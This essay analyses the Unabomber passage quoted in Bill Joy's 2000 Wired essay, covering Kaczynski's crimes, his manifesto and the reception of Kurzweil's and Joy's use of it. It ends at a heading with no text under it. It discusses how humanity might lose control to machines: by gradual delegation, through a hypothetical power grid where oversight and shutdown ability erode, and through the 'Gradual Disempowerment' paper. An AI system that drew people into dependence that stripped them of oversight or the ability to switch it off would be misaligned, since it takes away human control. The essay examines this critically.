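# The Unabomber quotation in Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"

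## What was the Wired essay, and who was the man it quoted?

Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay about the dangers of new technology, appeared in the April 2000 issue of Wired magazine. Joy, then chief scientist of the Californian computer and software maker Sun Microsystems, urged his fellow scientists to give up certain lines of research before the results could wipe out humanity. Near the start, he reprinted a long passage about what might become of people once machines can do everything better. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber," wrote the passage, which Joy had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kaczynski had killed three people in a bombing campaign from 1978 to 1995, and by 2000 he was serving a life sentence in a Colorado prison.

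### Joy's warning

Joy had helped build the industry he was warning. As a graduate student at Berkeley in the 1970s, he wrote software for the Unix operating system and sent it to other people with similar machines. The collection grew into Berkeley Unix, and so many people wanted it that he never finished his PhD. In the early 1980s he joined the other founders of Sun, where he designed microprocessors and helped create the Java programming language.

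The essay is about genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, which Joy abbreviates as GNR. Unlike bombs, the products of these fields might copy themselves, so an engineered germ or a tiny machine could multiply out of control. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and secret know-how. Joy expected GNR to require only knowledge, so that a small group, or one person, could cause destruction on a scale once possible only for a state. He considered moving into space and building defensive "shields", but rejected both, and thought the shields would be at least as dangerous as what they guarded against. He proposed instead what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by not pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. He admitted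 that policing such a ban among private companies would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, and he wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath.

John Markoff (2000), who covered the essay for The New York Times, noted that such warnings were old and had usually come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Joy was a leading computer researcher who had co-chaired a presidential commission on information technology. That same month, he also had a fairly cheerful cover story about computers in Fortune. He told Markoff that the Fortune piece dealt with the short term and the Wired essay with forces that would be harder to control. Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who was then on leave, was unimpressed. He said people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology because change frightens them.

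Joy expected to be called a Luddite. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, and their name has since become an insult for anyone who resists a new technology. A "neo-Luddite" is a modern opponent of technology. A few writers accept the term, but it too is often an insult. Joy insisted that he was no Luddite and pointed to his career as proof. He wrote that Kaczynski clearly was one, but that saying so did not answer his argument.

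### The bombings

Kaczynski grew up in Chicago, studied at Harvard and taught mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley. According to the FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008), a short history of the case, he later lived in Salt Lake City and then settled in a cabin near Lincoln, Montana. He and his brother David had built the cabin, which measured ten feet by fourteen.

According to Time's *The Unabomber* (2013), his first bomb injured a security guard at Northwestern University, near Chicago, on May 25, 1978. Fifteen more followed over the next 17 years. Investigators named the case UNABOM because the early targets were universities and airlines, and that name led to the nickname "Unabomber." The bombs killed three people and injured 23, or 24 by the FBI's count.

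*When the Unabomber Was Arrested*, in Smithsonian Magazine, lists some of the victims. Hugh Scrutton, a Sacramento computer store owner, was the first to die, in 1985. Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive, died at home in New Jersey in December 1994, and Gilbert Murray, a timber lobbyist, died in Sacramento the following April. The injured included the president of United Airlines and a secretary at Vanderbilt University. The FBI concluded that Kaczynski had picked names more or less at random from library research, which may explain why several of these people had little to do with the science he hated.

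One victim was Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale. In June 1993 he opened a package that exploded and maimed him. Two years later the bomber sent him a letter that mocked him for being dumb enough to open it, and said that many people resented what "techno-nerds like you" were doing to the world. Two other bombs had gone off at Berkeley, Joy's old university, in 1982 and 1985. Joy wrote that, like many of his colleagues, he felt he could easily have been the next target.

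### The manifesto

Kurzweil and Joy quoted a small part of Kaczynski's (1995) *Industrial Society and Its Future*, which newspapers called the Unabomber manifesto. It sets out his case against modern technology in about 35,000 words and 232 numbered paragraphs. Kaczynski worked alone, but he wrote as "we" and signed himself FC, for Freedom Club.

Kaczynski began his manifesto by calling the Industrial Revolution and its consequences "a disaster for the human race," for mostly psychological reasons. He thought people have a need, probably biological, for what he called the power process: they must have goals that take effort, work toward them largely under their own direction, and reach at least some of them. In his view, hunting for food meets this need but a job that provides food and shelter in return for obedience does not, so people in industrial societies take up "surrogate activities,"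 goals they adopt mainly to have something to pursue. He counted golf, stamp collecting and most scientific research among these. He blamed the frustrated power process for depression, anxiety, family violence and many other problems. He gave thin evidence for this, and in a closing note he conceded that some of his statements "may be flatly false."

In the middle of the manifesto, Kaczynski argues that reform cannot work. A car is optional at first, but once most people drive, cities spread, and a worker without one may have no way to reach the job. Each invention, such as the telephone, looks good when people consider it alone, yet together they leave everyone dependent on distant officials and technicians. He also argues that a society cannot keep the good parts of technology and drop the bad ones, because advanced medicine needs chemistry, computing and a rich economy. Laws and ethical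 codes eventually lapse, in his view, while the technology they restricted stays available.

Kaczynski concluded that overthrowing the whole technological system would be easier than permanently restraining any one part of it, and gave genetic engineering as an example. The relinquishment Joy proposed is a restraint of that kind, so Kaczynski had rejected Joy's answer to the main practical question five years before the essay appeared.

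Kaczynski wanted a worldwide revolution against the economic and technological foundations of industrial society, whoever governed, and he left open whether it would be violent. He wanted revolutionaries to add to the stresses on the system and spread an ideology that set wild nature against technology. After the collapse, they were to destroy the factories and burn the technical books so that nobody could rebuild. He accepted that a sudden breakdown would kill many people, because the world could no longer feed itself without advanced technology, but he argued that the system would keep growing and a later collapse would be worse. He also spent many pages attacking "leftism," by which he meant socialists, feminists, campaigners for minority rights and others, and he wanted such people kept out of the movement. He wrote that "we've had to kill people" to make a lasting impression on the public,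 because few would have read him otherwise.

The passage Kurzweil and Joy reprinted does not include Kaczynski's call for revolution. It consists of paragraphs 172 to 174 of the manifesto, from a part about possible futures. Five paragraphs later, Kaczynski concludes that it would be better to "dump the whole stinking system and take the consequences."

### Publication under threat

For years the bomber had explained almost nothing. On April 20, 1995, the day after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, he mailed four letters, and in one of them he offered The New York Times a bargain. He would stop trying to kill people if the Times or another widely read publication printed his manuscript and, in later years, three shorter follow-ups, but he reserved the right to keep destroying property. If nobody printed the manuscript, he would start building his next bomb.

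The manuscript arrived in late June, with a three-month deadline. Robert McFadden (1995) reported in *Times and The Washington Post Grant Mail Bomber's Demand* that the two newspapers gave the text to the FBI and in August printed extracts of about 3,000 words. Penthouse, a pornographic magazine that had also received a copy, offered to publish it in full, but the bomber had said he would kill one more person if it appeared only there. On September 19, 1995, The Washington Post carried the full text as an eight-page insert, and the Times paid half the cost.

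People who study the press had disagreed about whether the papers should print the manuscript. In the Post's own report, *Unabomber Manuscript Is Published*, Howard Kurtz (1995) summarized both views. Some thought the 35,000 words were worth printing for a chance to stop the killing. Others objected that nobody could know whether a terrorist would keep his word, and that giving in would invite similar demands. Arthur Sulzberger Jr., the publisher of the Times, replied that if the bomber broke his word and kept killing, the papers would have lost only the cost of newsprint. On the risk of further demands, he said that a man with a 17-year record of bombing was a unique case. Neither he nor Donald Graham, the publisher of the Post, defended the text as news. Graham said there was no journalistic reason to print it, and both men cited public safety and the advice of the attorney general and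 the FBI director.

Another motive for the investigators was that a reader might recognize the author. *Teamwork in the UNABOMB Case*, from the Society of Former Special Agents of the FBI, describes this as the agents' overwhelming view and the editors as very reluctant to be seen helping the police. Former agents have an obvious interest in remembering it that way, but Kurtz reported on the day of publication that the FBI was already showing the manuscript to professors around Chicago in case one of them remembered a student who argued like that, which partly supports their account.

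The plan worked through Kaczynski's family rather than a professor. Linda Patrik, the wife of his brother David, suspected him. David did not believe it at first, but he compared the manifesto with Ted's old letters. In January 1996 he approached the FBI through a lawyer, according to Time. The FBI's own comparison of the writings helped it obtain a search warrant, and on April 3, 1996, agents arrested Kaczynski at the cabin. They found 40,000 handwritten pages of journals and one finished bomb, ready to mail. No bomb had gone off since the manifesto appeared, but the finished one leaves some doubt about how long he would have kept his side of the bargain. His lawyers planned an insanity defense, which he opposed because it would have discredited his ideas. He pleaded guilty in January 1998, received life without parole, and died in 2023.

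Gelernter discussed the newspapers' decision to publish the Unabomber's tract in his 1997 memoir, *Drawing Life*. Joy quotes him in the Wired essay's first footnote, which is attached to the last line of the passage. Gelernter wrote that agreeing to publish meant giving in to terrorism, and that the Unabomber might have been lying anyway. On the other hand, publishing might stop the killing, or someone might read the tract and guess who wrote it, "and that is exactly what happened." He would still have told the papers not to publish, but he added, "I'm glad they didn't ask me. I guess." Joy says that he agrees with Gelernter, and he was under no threat himself when he reprinted the passage.

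### Early readers

Others took the manifesto seriously as an argument before Joy and Kurzweil did. It spread quickly online, and a few academics and critics treated it as social theory well before 1999. Some people who shared its opposition to technology disliked it. In *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society*, a long essay in the anti-technology magazine Fifth Estate, T. Fulano (1996) compared Kaczynski unfavorably with Thoreau and called the manifesto a "nihilistic epistle," but declined to condemn or condone the man.

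Others noticed how much Kaczynski resembled the people he attacked. In *Wild Nature*, the critic Mark Dery argued that Kaczynski shared a libertarian contempt for politics with the editors of Wired, the magazine that would later publish Joy's essay. Dery quoted Kevin Kelly, Wired's executive editor, who had read the manifesto within days of its publication. Kelly remarked on its tidy numbered paragraphs and called Kaczynski "a geek" and "one of us."

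The warmest response came from Michael Weinstein, a political scientist at Purdue University, in a newspaper column he wrote while Kaczynski was still only a suspect. Weinstein had put off reading the manifesto because political theorists learn to distrust ideas that spread through force. A student and a colleague persuaded him to read it, and he called it the most profound work of social theory he had read in "the Clinton era." He was impressed by its forecast. As Weinstein summarized it, technology had to fit the limits of the human body and mind until the 20th century, but now it could begin to produce better organisms to look after it, and people might be replaced. He acknowledged that science fiction and academic theory had already explored this idea, but he thought Kaczynski contributed the "unblinking realism" of his analysis.

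## What does the quoted passage argue?

Kaczynski supposes, without trying to prove it, that computer scientists succeed in building machines that can do everything better than people can. In paragraph 171 of the manifesto, just before the passage begins, he asks readers to suppose that industrial society survives the next few decades and gets its bugs worked out, and he wonders what it would be like. Paragraph 172 adds the intelligent machines, which would presumably do all the work. He sees two possibilities, that the machines might make all their own decisions or that people might keep control over them. He discusses rule by machines in paragraph 173 and human control in paragraph 174, and expects both to end badly.

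### If the machines decide

Kaczynski thinks nobody can predict how such machines would behave, and says only that the human race would be at their mercy. He expects readers to object that people would never be foolish enough to hand over all their power, and he partly agrees. But he thinks people could easily drift into depending on the machines so heavily that they would have to accept whatever the machines decided, without anyone giving power away on purpose or the machines seizing it.

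The passage describes a drift into dependence on machines as society and its problems become more complex and machines become more intelligent. People let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results than their own. Eventually the decisions that keep everything running are too complex for people to make intelligently, and the machines are in "effective control." People can't switch them off because they depend on them so much that doing so "would amount to suicide."

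No one in this scenario has to intend harm, and each choice to delegate makes sense at the time. Kaczynski had already made a similar point in paragraph 159, about techniques for controlling human behavior. He thought people would resist such control if someone introduced it all at once, but that a long series of small advances would never provoke effective resistance. Joy's friend Danny Hillis, a well-known designer of supercomputers, told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis was talking about Kurzweil's scenario, in which humans merge with robots, but he was reassured by the same slow pace that Kaczynski thought would lead people to lose control.

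### If an elite keeps control

Kaczynski considers what would happen if people kept control of the machines. Ordinary people might control their own cars and computers, he writes, but a "tiny elite" would control the large systems, as he thinks one already does. He argues that better techniques would give this elite more power over everyone else than it has now, and that everyone else would be a useless burden because human work would no longer be necessary.

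What happens next depends on the elite's character. If its members are ruthless, they may exterminate the rest of humanity. If they are humane, they may use propaganda, or psychological or biological techniques, to lower the birth rate until the rest die out. If they are "soft-hearted liberals," they may look after everyone, like good shepherds. They would meet people's physical needs, raise children under psychologically healthy conditions, give everyone a hobby, and send anyone still dissatisfied for "treatment."

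Kaczynski lists life under the shepherds alongside extermination because it would frustrate the power process, the need to pursue and reach goals by one's own effort. He divides human drives into those that people can satisfy with very little effort, those that take serious effort, and those that nobody can satisfy. Only the drives that take serious effort serve the power process. Getting food takes a hunter serious effort, but under the shepherds it would take none. Kaczynski imagines a man who can have anything by wishing for it. The man enjoys himself at first, then becomes bored and demoralized, and may end up clinically depressed. To prevent this on a large scale, the shepherds would have to re-engineer people, either removing their need for the power process or diverting it into some harmless hobby. Kaczynski concedes that such people might be happy, but he says they would not be free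 and compares them to domestic animals.

The weakest part of the argument is Kaczynski's claim that life under the shepherds will "of course" be purposeless. His own manifesto contains reasons to doubt it. He admits that some idle aristocrats have escaped boredom, such as Emperor Hirohito of Japan, who became a distinguished marine biologist. He classes Hirohito's research as a surrogate activity and asserts that such activities leave most people less than satisfied. He also says that love and status still take effort in modern society, and machines that grew all the food would not obviously change that. He replies that, for most people, these social goals take too little effort to supply the missing purpose, but he offers almost no evidence.

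The conclusion also depends on a value judgment. Someone who cares more about happiness than freedom could accept the shepherds' world, including its engineering of people. Kaczynski had explained in paragraph 168 that freedom and dignity mattered more to him than a long life or avoiding pain. Joy did not quote that paragraph or define the phrase "power process", which appears in the passage.

### The wording, and what Joy's readers did not see

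Joy's reprint has the heading "The New Luddite Challenge," whereas in the manifesto these paragraphs come under "The Future." The rest is almost identical. Where the manifesto has people letting machines make "more and more of their decisions," the Wired text has only "more of their decisions," which slightly weakens the sense of a drift. Joy's version also has "machines" instead of "machine" in the line about switching off, and a few small words are moved or missing.

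Some of this may come from differences between copies of the manifesto. The Post's online copy of Kaczynski's text includes corrections that the paper printed three days after publication, and Fulano, the Fifth Estate essayist, had already quoted the line with "machines" in 1996. In *Technological Slavery*, a collection of his writings, Kaczynski (2010) complained that earlier printings had left out parts of sentences and even whole sentences, sometimes obscuring an entire paragraph. The three paragraphs in Wired were not altered that seriously.

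The cut after paragraph 174 matters more, because it makes the passage look more like a complete proof in Wired than it does in the manifesto, where it is part of a longer and looser set of guesses. In paragraph 175, Kaczynski considers what happens if computer scientists fail to create artificial intelligence. Machines still take over the simpler jobs, so people with less ability cannot find work, while those who keep their jobs need ever more training and have to be ever more docile. In paragraph 176, he combines the scenarios and imagines that machines do the important work while people keep busy by shining each other's shoes, driving each other around in taxis and waiting on each other's tables. He calls this a "thoroughly contemptible" end for humanity. In paragraph 177, he admits that his scenarios "do not exhaust all the possibilities," although he cannot think of a plausible one that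 is any more appealing.

### A power grid as a test case

The passage gives no example of machines taking over decisions, but a hypothetical one makes its argument easier to judge. In this example, a city's electricity depends on a control room, where engineers decide which power stations should run and which lines should carry the load.

The process begins with growing complexity. As households install solar panels and batteries and buy electric cars, the engineers have to balance millions of small devices instead of a few dozen power stations. The company could stop the process at this point by limiting what people connect, or by splitting the grid into smaller networks that a person can understand, though customers might not like the limits.

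The company then buys a program that recommends settings. Over a year, its settings lead to fewer blackouts and lower bills than the engineers' own. Kaczynski assumes that machine decisions really are better, but a better average doesn't prove this. The program might do well on ordinary days and terribly in a rare ice storm, which would give the engineers a good reason to keep the final say.

Suppose they have no such reason. An engineer who overrides the program has to explain any blackout that follows, but one who accepts its advice can blame the program. Soon the engineers approve everything, and the company lets the program act by itself. A regulator could require a person to approve each major change, but that would help only if the person had the time and knowledge to refuse, and sometimes refused.

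Next, the engineers lose the ability to take over. The experienced ones retire, and the company rebuilds the grid around split-second adjustments that no human could make. It could instead hold regular drills and maintain a simpler manual system, but those precautions would cost money every year and might not be useful for decades, so they would be easy to cut.

By now, shutting down the program would cut off power to hospitals and water pumps. Kaczynski compares such a shutdown to suicide, but the comparison works only if the city has to choose between this program and no program. The city might be able to install a competitor's program, or go back to last year's version, without losing power. It would then depend on machines in general but not on any particular one. It would lose this option if every available program had the same fault, or if nobody could still tell a good program from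 a bad one.

The sequence can stop at any of these steps. But Kaczynski claims only that people "might easily" drift into dependence, and the example suggests that this modest claim is reasonable. Nearly every precaution means spending money or giving up convenience now to protect against a danger that may never come.

### Could people share control?

Kaczynski presents a choice between machine control and human control, but people could let machines run some things and keep control of others, as he partly admits in paragraph 176. He makes a bigger leap in paragraph 174, where he concludes that human control would mean control by a tiny elite. His only support is the remark that this is already true today. He does not consider whether elections, courts or competing companies might spread control more widely.

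Kilty (2000) raised this objection in *Bill Joy's Fears*, a point-by-point reply on his personal website. He could not imagine politicians leaving themselves out of any elite, and he thought they owed more of their power to voters every year. He added that voters existed, even if they might be ignorant and superstitious. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Joy also quotes, similarly suggested that robot industries in a completely free market would price humans out of existence, but that governments could tax those industries and support people "in high style," perhaps for a long time. Moravec's arrangement resembles the rule of the good shepherds, except that the people it supports might also elect the government.

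Kaczynski implies that voters would lose their influence once nobody needed their work, since he calls the masses superfluous, but he does not explain how they would lose the vote or why it would stop mattering. Kilty doubted that they would become superfluous, because the economy seemed to him to need every available worker. American employers were struggling to find enough workers in 2000, but the passage is about a world in which machines do every job better than people.

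In paragraph 163, Kaczynski says that even the few people with real power will probably have very limited freedom, because their behavior will also be regulated. If machine decisions bring better results, the elite have the same reason to delegate as everyone else, and perhaps a stronger one, since they have more to run. Elite rule could therefore turn into rule by machines. Kaczynski treats the two as alternatives and does not explore this possibility.

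### Does dependence mean losing control?

James Woudhuysen, who writes about design and technology, thought Joy and Kaczynski were wrong to fear dependence on machines. In *Tidings of Joy (NOT)* (2000), an attack on the Wired essay written for designers and manufacturers, he denied that people were drifting unconsciously toward domination by robots. He wrote that growing dependence on machines had been the story of human development since ancient times, "and a good thing too." New designs had always caused unexpected problems, and earlier generations had accepted this as part of progress. He also accused Joy of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops on its own, whatever people choose. He thought Joy had forgotten how much labor and money it takes to turn a scientific possibility into a product. A round of new chip factories already cost hundreds of billions of dollars,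 and Woudhuysen doubted that anyone would pay for machines that made everything. He also doubted that truly intelligent machines were possible.

Woudhuysen is right that people have depended on tools for thousands of years and mostly benefited. But most earlier machines replaced muscle or a fixed routine and left the decisions to people. A farmer who depends on a plow, for example, still decides where to plow. Kaczynski is asking what happens when machines make the decisions too, so the good record of older machines is only limited reassurance. Woudhuysen's doubt about machine intelligence challenges the passage's premise more directly, but it looks much weaker now than it did in 2000.

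Kilty also thought that dependence was normal, though he sounded more resigned. He wrote that it was "too late to worry" because the Earth could not support anything like its present population without technology. Even to complain about this, he had to use Microsoft's word processor and a format that web browsers could read. He had no control over any of that, but he did not find it much of a burden.

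Fulano (the pen name of David Watson) replied to the manifesto four years before Joy's essay. He agreed that people were already dependent on machines and found it appalling. He quoted the line about switching off the machines and answered that Kaczynski was advocating "precisely this suicide." Kaczynski warned that people would die if the machines stopped, yet he also called for a revolution to stop them. Fulano compared him to an International Monetary Fund adviser who prescribes "shock therapy" for a poor country and accepts that some of its people will starve. Fulano wanted people to back out of industrial society carefully and together.

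Kaczynski answered that a later collapse would be worse, and that revolutionaries could bring down the system only if it was already likely to break down by itself. But the passage describes a society that has survived and works smoothly. An early collapse would save lives there only if the machines or the elite later turned out to be murderous. If the elite are instead good shepherds who keep everyone fed and healthy, Kaczynski has to rely on his view that freedom matters more than a long life, which many of the people who would starve in the collapse might not share.

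Dependence may not amount to a loss of control. Airline passengers depend completely on the pilot, but they chose the destination, and the airline can replace a bad pilot. People could depend on machines in a similar way, as long as they set the goals, noticed when the machines failed to meet them, and had an alternative. The passage's argument holds only if people lose these abilities along with the ability to make the decisions themselves, which Kaczynski assumes they will.

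In the foreword to *Technological Slavery*, Kaczynski makes a more careful claim. He accepts that people can decide what to do with a particular technology at a particular time, but says they cannot control the overall development of technology or its long-term effects on society. He credits the idea mainly to Jacques Ellul, a French critic of technology, and finds hints of it in the writer Samuel Butler as early as the 1860s. On this view, the invented city might keep its manual controls even as people lost control of the society around it. This claim is harder to refute than the one about switching machines off, because controlling one technology does not count against it. Joy's example of the United States giving up biological weapons shows that a government can reject one technology, but Kaczynski could reply that the rest kept advancing.

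### A similar argument in 2025

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a more detailed case for this kind of drift. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well largely because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and consumers. If AI systems take over those roles, that reason disappears, even if no machine seizes power. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose out to those that did not. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to listen to its citizens, much as some oil-rich governments can ignore theirs. This argument supplies the step missing from Kaczynski's account of the elite, and it also answers Kilty's faith in voters. In one of the paper's bleaker scenarios, people live like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand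 nor influence. That is very close to Kaczynski's domestic animals, but the paper cites neither him nor Joy.

Kaczynski's people lose control because the decisions become too complex for them, whereas the people in Kulveit and colleagues' paper might understand what was happening and still be unable to stop it, because anyone who resisted would fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues also want to fix the system that Kaczynski wanted to destroy. They suggest measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenues and strengthening democracy. They admit that limits on AI would probably be stopgaps and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the assumption, shared by such scenarios, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose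 power. Kaczynski's passage has the same weakness, since it begins by supposing that industrial society survives and runs smoothly.

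## Why did Kurzweil print the passage, and why did Joy repeat it?

Joy found the passage in Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Kurzweil predicted that computers would match the memory and speed of the human brain by around 2020, and that by the end of the century people and machines would have merged so completely that there would be no clear line between them. Kurzweil, who had invented a machine that reads print aloud to blind people, expected most of this future to be good. According to the book's jacket, life in the new millennium "no longer seems daunting" in his hands.

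### How Kurzweil presented it

The passage appears near the end of a chapter on what computers could do in 1999, just after Kurzweil describes his own companies and the satisfaction he gets from helping disabled people. It runs about 600 words under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge" and describes machines that take over decisions and an elite that might control them. Kurzweil does not introduce the passage, and he names Theodore Kaczynski only after its last line.

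Kurzweil also puts the author's name after the quotations that open his other chapters and sections, so he may have named the Unabomber late only out of habit. But most of those quotations are only a line or two long, from people like Oscar Wilde, and readers see the words and the name together. Here, as Joy noted, they had to turn the page to find out who wrote the passage. The heading also came from Kurzweil's book, where it covers a discussion several pages long, but in Joy's essay it looks like the title of the passage. Most of the small changes to the manifesto's wording were already in Kurzweil's book.

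After the signature, Kurzweil turns from Kaczynski to the Luddites, whose story he tells with some sympathy. The weavers lost their living, and it was little comfort to them that others would find work building the new machines. He admits that his own synthesizers annoyed the musicians' union when advertising agencies began using them instead of live players. But he thinks that, over the long run, automation has created more and better jobs than it has destroyed. About a third of Americans had jobs in 1870 and about two thirds in 1998, and output per person grew at least tenfold over that period.

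Those figures are no reply to Kaczynski, who was supposing machines that do everything better than people. Kurzweil seems to realize this. He pictures employment as a ladder of skills, with machines removing the bottom rungs while new ones appear at the top, and he asks what happens when the ladder rises beyond any human's ability. He says that by then education will not be enough and people will have to merge with their technology to keep up. If they did, Kaczynski's choice between human and machine control would lose its meaning, because humans and machines would no longer be separate. Kaczynski would hardly have called this an escape, since he dreaded a future in which people had to be re-engineered to fit the system.

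Kurzweil only then returns to Kaczynski. He grants that Kaczynski makes "a compelling case for the dangers and damages" that came with industrialization, but rejects his remedy, a return to nature, because there is too little nature left and too many people. "For better or worse," he concludes, "we're stuck with technology." He identifies the source as the Unabomber manifesto, but does not mention the killings until the dialogue that follows.

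Some of Kurzweil's own forecasts closely resemble the passage. In his version of 2019, people make few important decisions without consulting machines, and the law still requires a human to take responsibility for a transaction, even when a machine started it. He describes computers as "outwardly subservient to apparent human control." In his version of 2009, public assistance and general prosperity keep a large underclass politically quiet, much as the soft-hearted liberals in Kaczynski's passage would. Kurzweil reports all this neutrally and does not connect it with the quotation.

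### The argument with Molly

Kurzweil ends his chapters by talking with an invented reader, whom he names Molly in the next chapter. Here she asks whether people are already as dependent on computers as Kaczynski feared. Kurzweil says they are, but that the machines are not yet intelligent enough for the rest of the scenario.

Molly then asks why he quoted Kaczynski at all. Kurzweil says the manifesto is as persuasive as anything else on the psychological, social and environmental harm that technology does. He also cites the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who had called its language "clear, precise and calm." Molly objects that the Luddites would not want Kaczynski as their symbol, and that Kurzweil is discrediting their movement by making him their spokesman. Kurzweil concedes that the objection is legitimate. He says he could defend the quotation as an example of violent Luddism,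 which he expects to see more of in the coming century. Molly doesn't believe that he was only giving an example, and he admits that he was surprised by how much of the manifesto he agreed with.

Kurzweil agreed most with a different part of the manifesto, where Kaczynski argues that modern technology is a single system and that nobody can keep the good parts and drop the bad ones. Kurzweil quotes this at length and comments, "So far, so good." He disagrees with Kaczynski's next step, that the bad outweighs the good, though he doesn't think this judgment is crazy. He thinks the gains are worth the risk, but calls this a belief that he can't easily demonstrate. Besides health and wealth, he values the growth of knowledge, which he calls a spiritual quest. When Molly asks whether he would risk the survival of the human race for that, he answers, "Yeah, basically."

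Molly is still uncomfortable with a confessed murderer as a spokesman. Kurzweil says he is glad Kaczynski is in prison, but adds that terrorism is unfortunately effective, "and that's why it survives." Molly thinks terrorism undermines the cause it publicizes, because people decide that the terrorist's ideas must be crazy or at least misguided. Kurzweil accepts that people react this way, but suggests they also partly think that anyone who goes to such extremes must feel very strongly, that there may be something in the ideas, and that a more moderate version might be legitimate. Molly says this sounds like Hitler's "big lie." Kurzweil sees a similarity, but points out that Hitler's views were as extreme as his methods, whereas a modern terrorist's views may or may not be.

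Kurzweil gives no evidence for how common either reaction is. His remark about survival is also weak, since terrorists may keep using violence for attention or revenge even if it wins no one over. Still, his own chapter is a small example of the publicity he had in mind. Without the bombs, the newspapers would almost certainly not have printed the manifesto, and he would have had nothing to quote. He also wrote both halves of the conversation, so more than a year before Joy's essay appeared, he had thought of the obvious objection to quoting Kaczynski, had a sympathetic reader raise it, and printed the passage anyway.

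Kurzweil later gave another reason in a panel discussion printed as *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002). He said that critics had faulted his first book for paying too little attention to the dangers of technology, so he had decided to focus on them in this one. In his words, Joy had "picked up on the downside scenarios." The book is mostly about what people stand to gain, but his explanation makes sense of this chapter, where he needed someone to argue against him and chose his best-known opponent.

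### From a hotel bar to Wired

Joy dates his unease to a day in the autumn of 1998, at a technology conference run by the writer George Gilder. He was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when Kurzweil joined them. Kurzweil and Searle resumed an argument from a panel that Joy had missed. Kurzweil said that people were going to become robots or merge with them. Searle said this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious.

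Joy had always considered such talk science fiction. He took it seriously this time largely because he respected Kurzweil for his "proven ability to imagine and create the future." Kurzweil gave him part of the unpublished book, which made Joy more uneasy because he felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers. The passage that Kurzweil quoted from the Unabomber troubled him most.

In Wired, Joy introduces the passage only as "a passage detailing a dystopian scenario." He has just been describing Kurzweil's book, so anyone who didn't recognize the text would naturally assume Kurzweil wrote it. Joy reprints all three paragraphs before revealing that they are by Kaczynski, and explains that readers of the book don't find out until they turn the page either. This technique, delayed attribution, lets readers form an opinion of the reasoning before they learn whose it is. They must then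 decide whether the name is a reason to change their minds. Joy withheld the name deliberately, though in Kurzweil's book the delay may have been an accident of layout.

Joy immediately adds, "I am no apologist for Kaczynski," and calls the bombings murderous and, in his view, criminally insane. He mentions the three deaths, the injury to his friend David Gelernter, and his own fear that he could have been next. He says he printed the passage because, though it was difficult to acknowledge, he "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage" and felt compelled to confront it.

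Joy's endorsement is narrower than Kurzweil's. Kurzweil agreed with much of the manifesto and stressed how sane its author sounded, while Joy vouches for three paragraphs and calls their author's crimes insane. Joy was also much closer to the violence, because the Unabomber had maimed a friend of his. That makes it harder to suspect Joy than Kurzweil of enjoying a provocation.

Joy spends little time on the argument, however. He says that it describes unintended consequences, and compares it to the overuse of antibiotics, which has bred resistant bacteria, and the use of DDT, which bred resistant mosquitoes. He blames complexity, because a change to one part of a complicated system spreads in ways that are hard to predict. This is sensible, but it doesn't quite match Kaczynski's passage, in which people lose control because the machines work so well that nobody wants to overrule them, whereas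 antibiotics and DDT cause trouble when they stop working. Joy doesn't go through the steps of the argument, ask where the process might stop, or discuss the elite.

Joy later comes closer to Kaczynski's ideas, without naming him. He writes that in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, "a sequence of small, individually sensible advances" builds up great power and great danger, which is the same kind of drift Kaczynski describes. Near the end, he says that people need meaningful challenges and enough scope in their lives to be happy. This resembles Kaczynski's "power process", but Joy draws on the Dalai Lama and an ancient Greek definition of happiness.

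### Friends, Moravec and Hillis

Before he wrote the essay, Joy would hand friends Kurzweil's book, let them read the quotation, and watch their reaction when they saw who had written it. He doesn't say how they reacted. Some may have agreed with every word and been horrified, or some may have recognized the manifesto from its first line. His account shows that the surprise had made an impression on him and that he wanted to pass it on, but it doesn't show how persuasive other people found the argument.

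Around the same time, Joy read *Robot* by Hans Moravec, who had helped found a large robotics research program at Carnegie Mellon University. Joy found the book "surprisingly supportive of Kaczynski's argument" and tried it on his friends as well. Moravec compares people to the marsupials that once lived in South America. After a land bridge joined the continent to North America, slightly more efficient mammals came south and eliminated almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec argues that superior robots would do the same to humans by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space. Taxes might delay this, but Joy understood Moravec to believe that robots would eventually replace people.

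Joy follows Kaczynski's prediction with one that sounds even worse from Moravec, a leading roboticist, so readers can't easily dismiss the idea as a terrorist's fantasy. But Moravec supports Kaczynski's conclusion more than his reasoning. In Moravec's account, humans lose a competition for resources, whereas in Kaczynski's they let machines make their decisions because the machines make better ones. Someone could accept either account and reject the other. Moravec also describes the prospect without much distress, which Joy seems to have found as disturbing as the prospect itself.

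Joy then flew to Los Angeles to have dinner with Danny Hillis and his wife, Pati. He trusted Hillis's knowledge of computing and physics more than anyone else's. Hillis was also known for thinking about the distant future, and had started a foundation that was building a clock to last 10,000 years. Joy went through his "now-familiar routine" of presenting disturbing ideas and passages. Hillis told him that people would get used to the changes, but he was talking about merging with robots, so it is not clear what he thought of Kaczynski. Joy remembered afterward that Kurzweil's book also quotes Hillis, who said he would take a body of silicon if it let him live to 200.

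### Kurzweil holds back the name again

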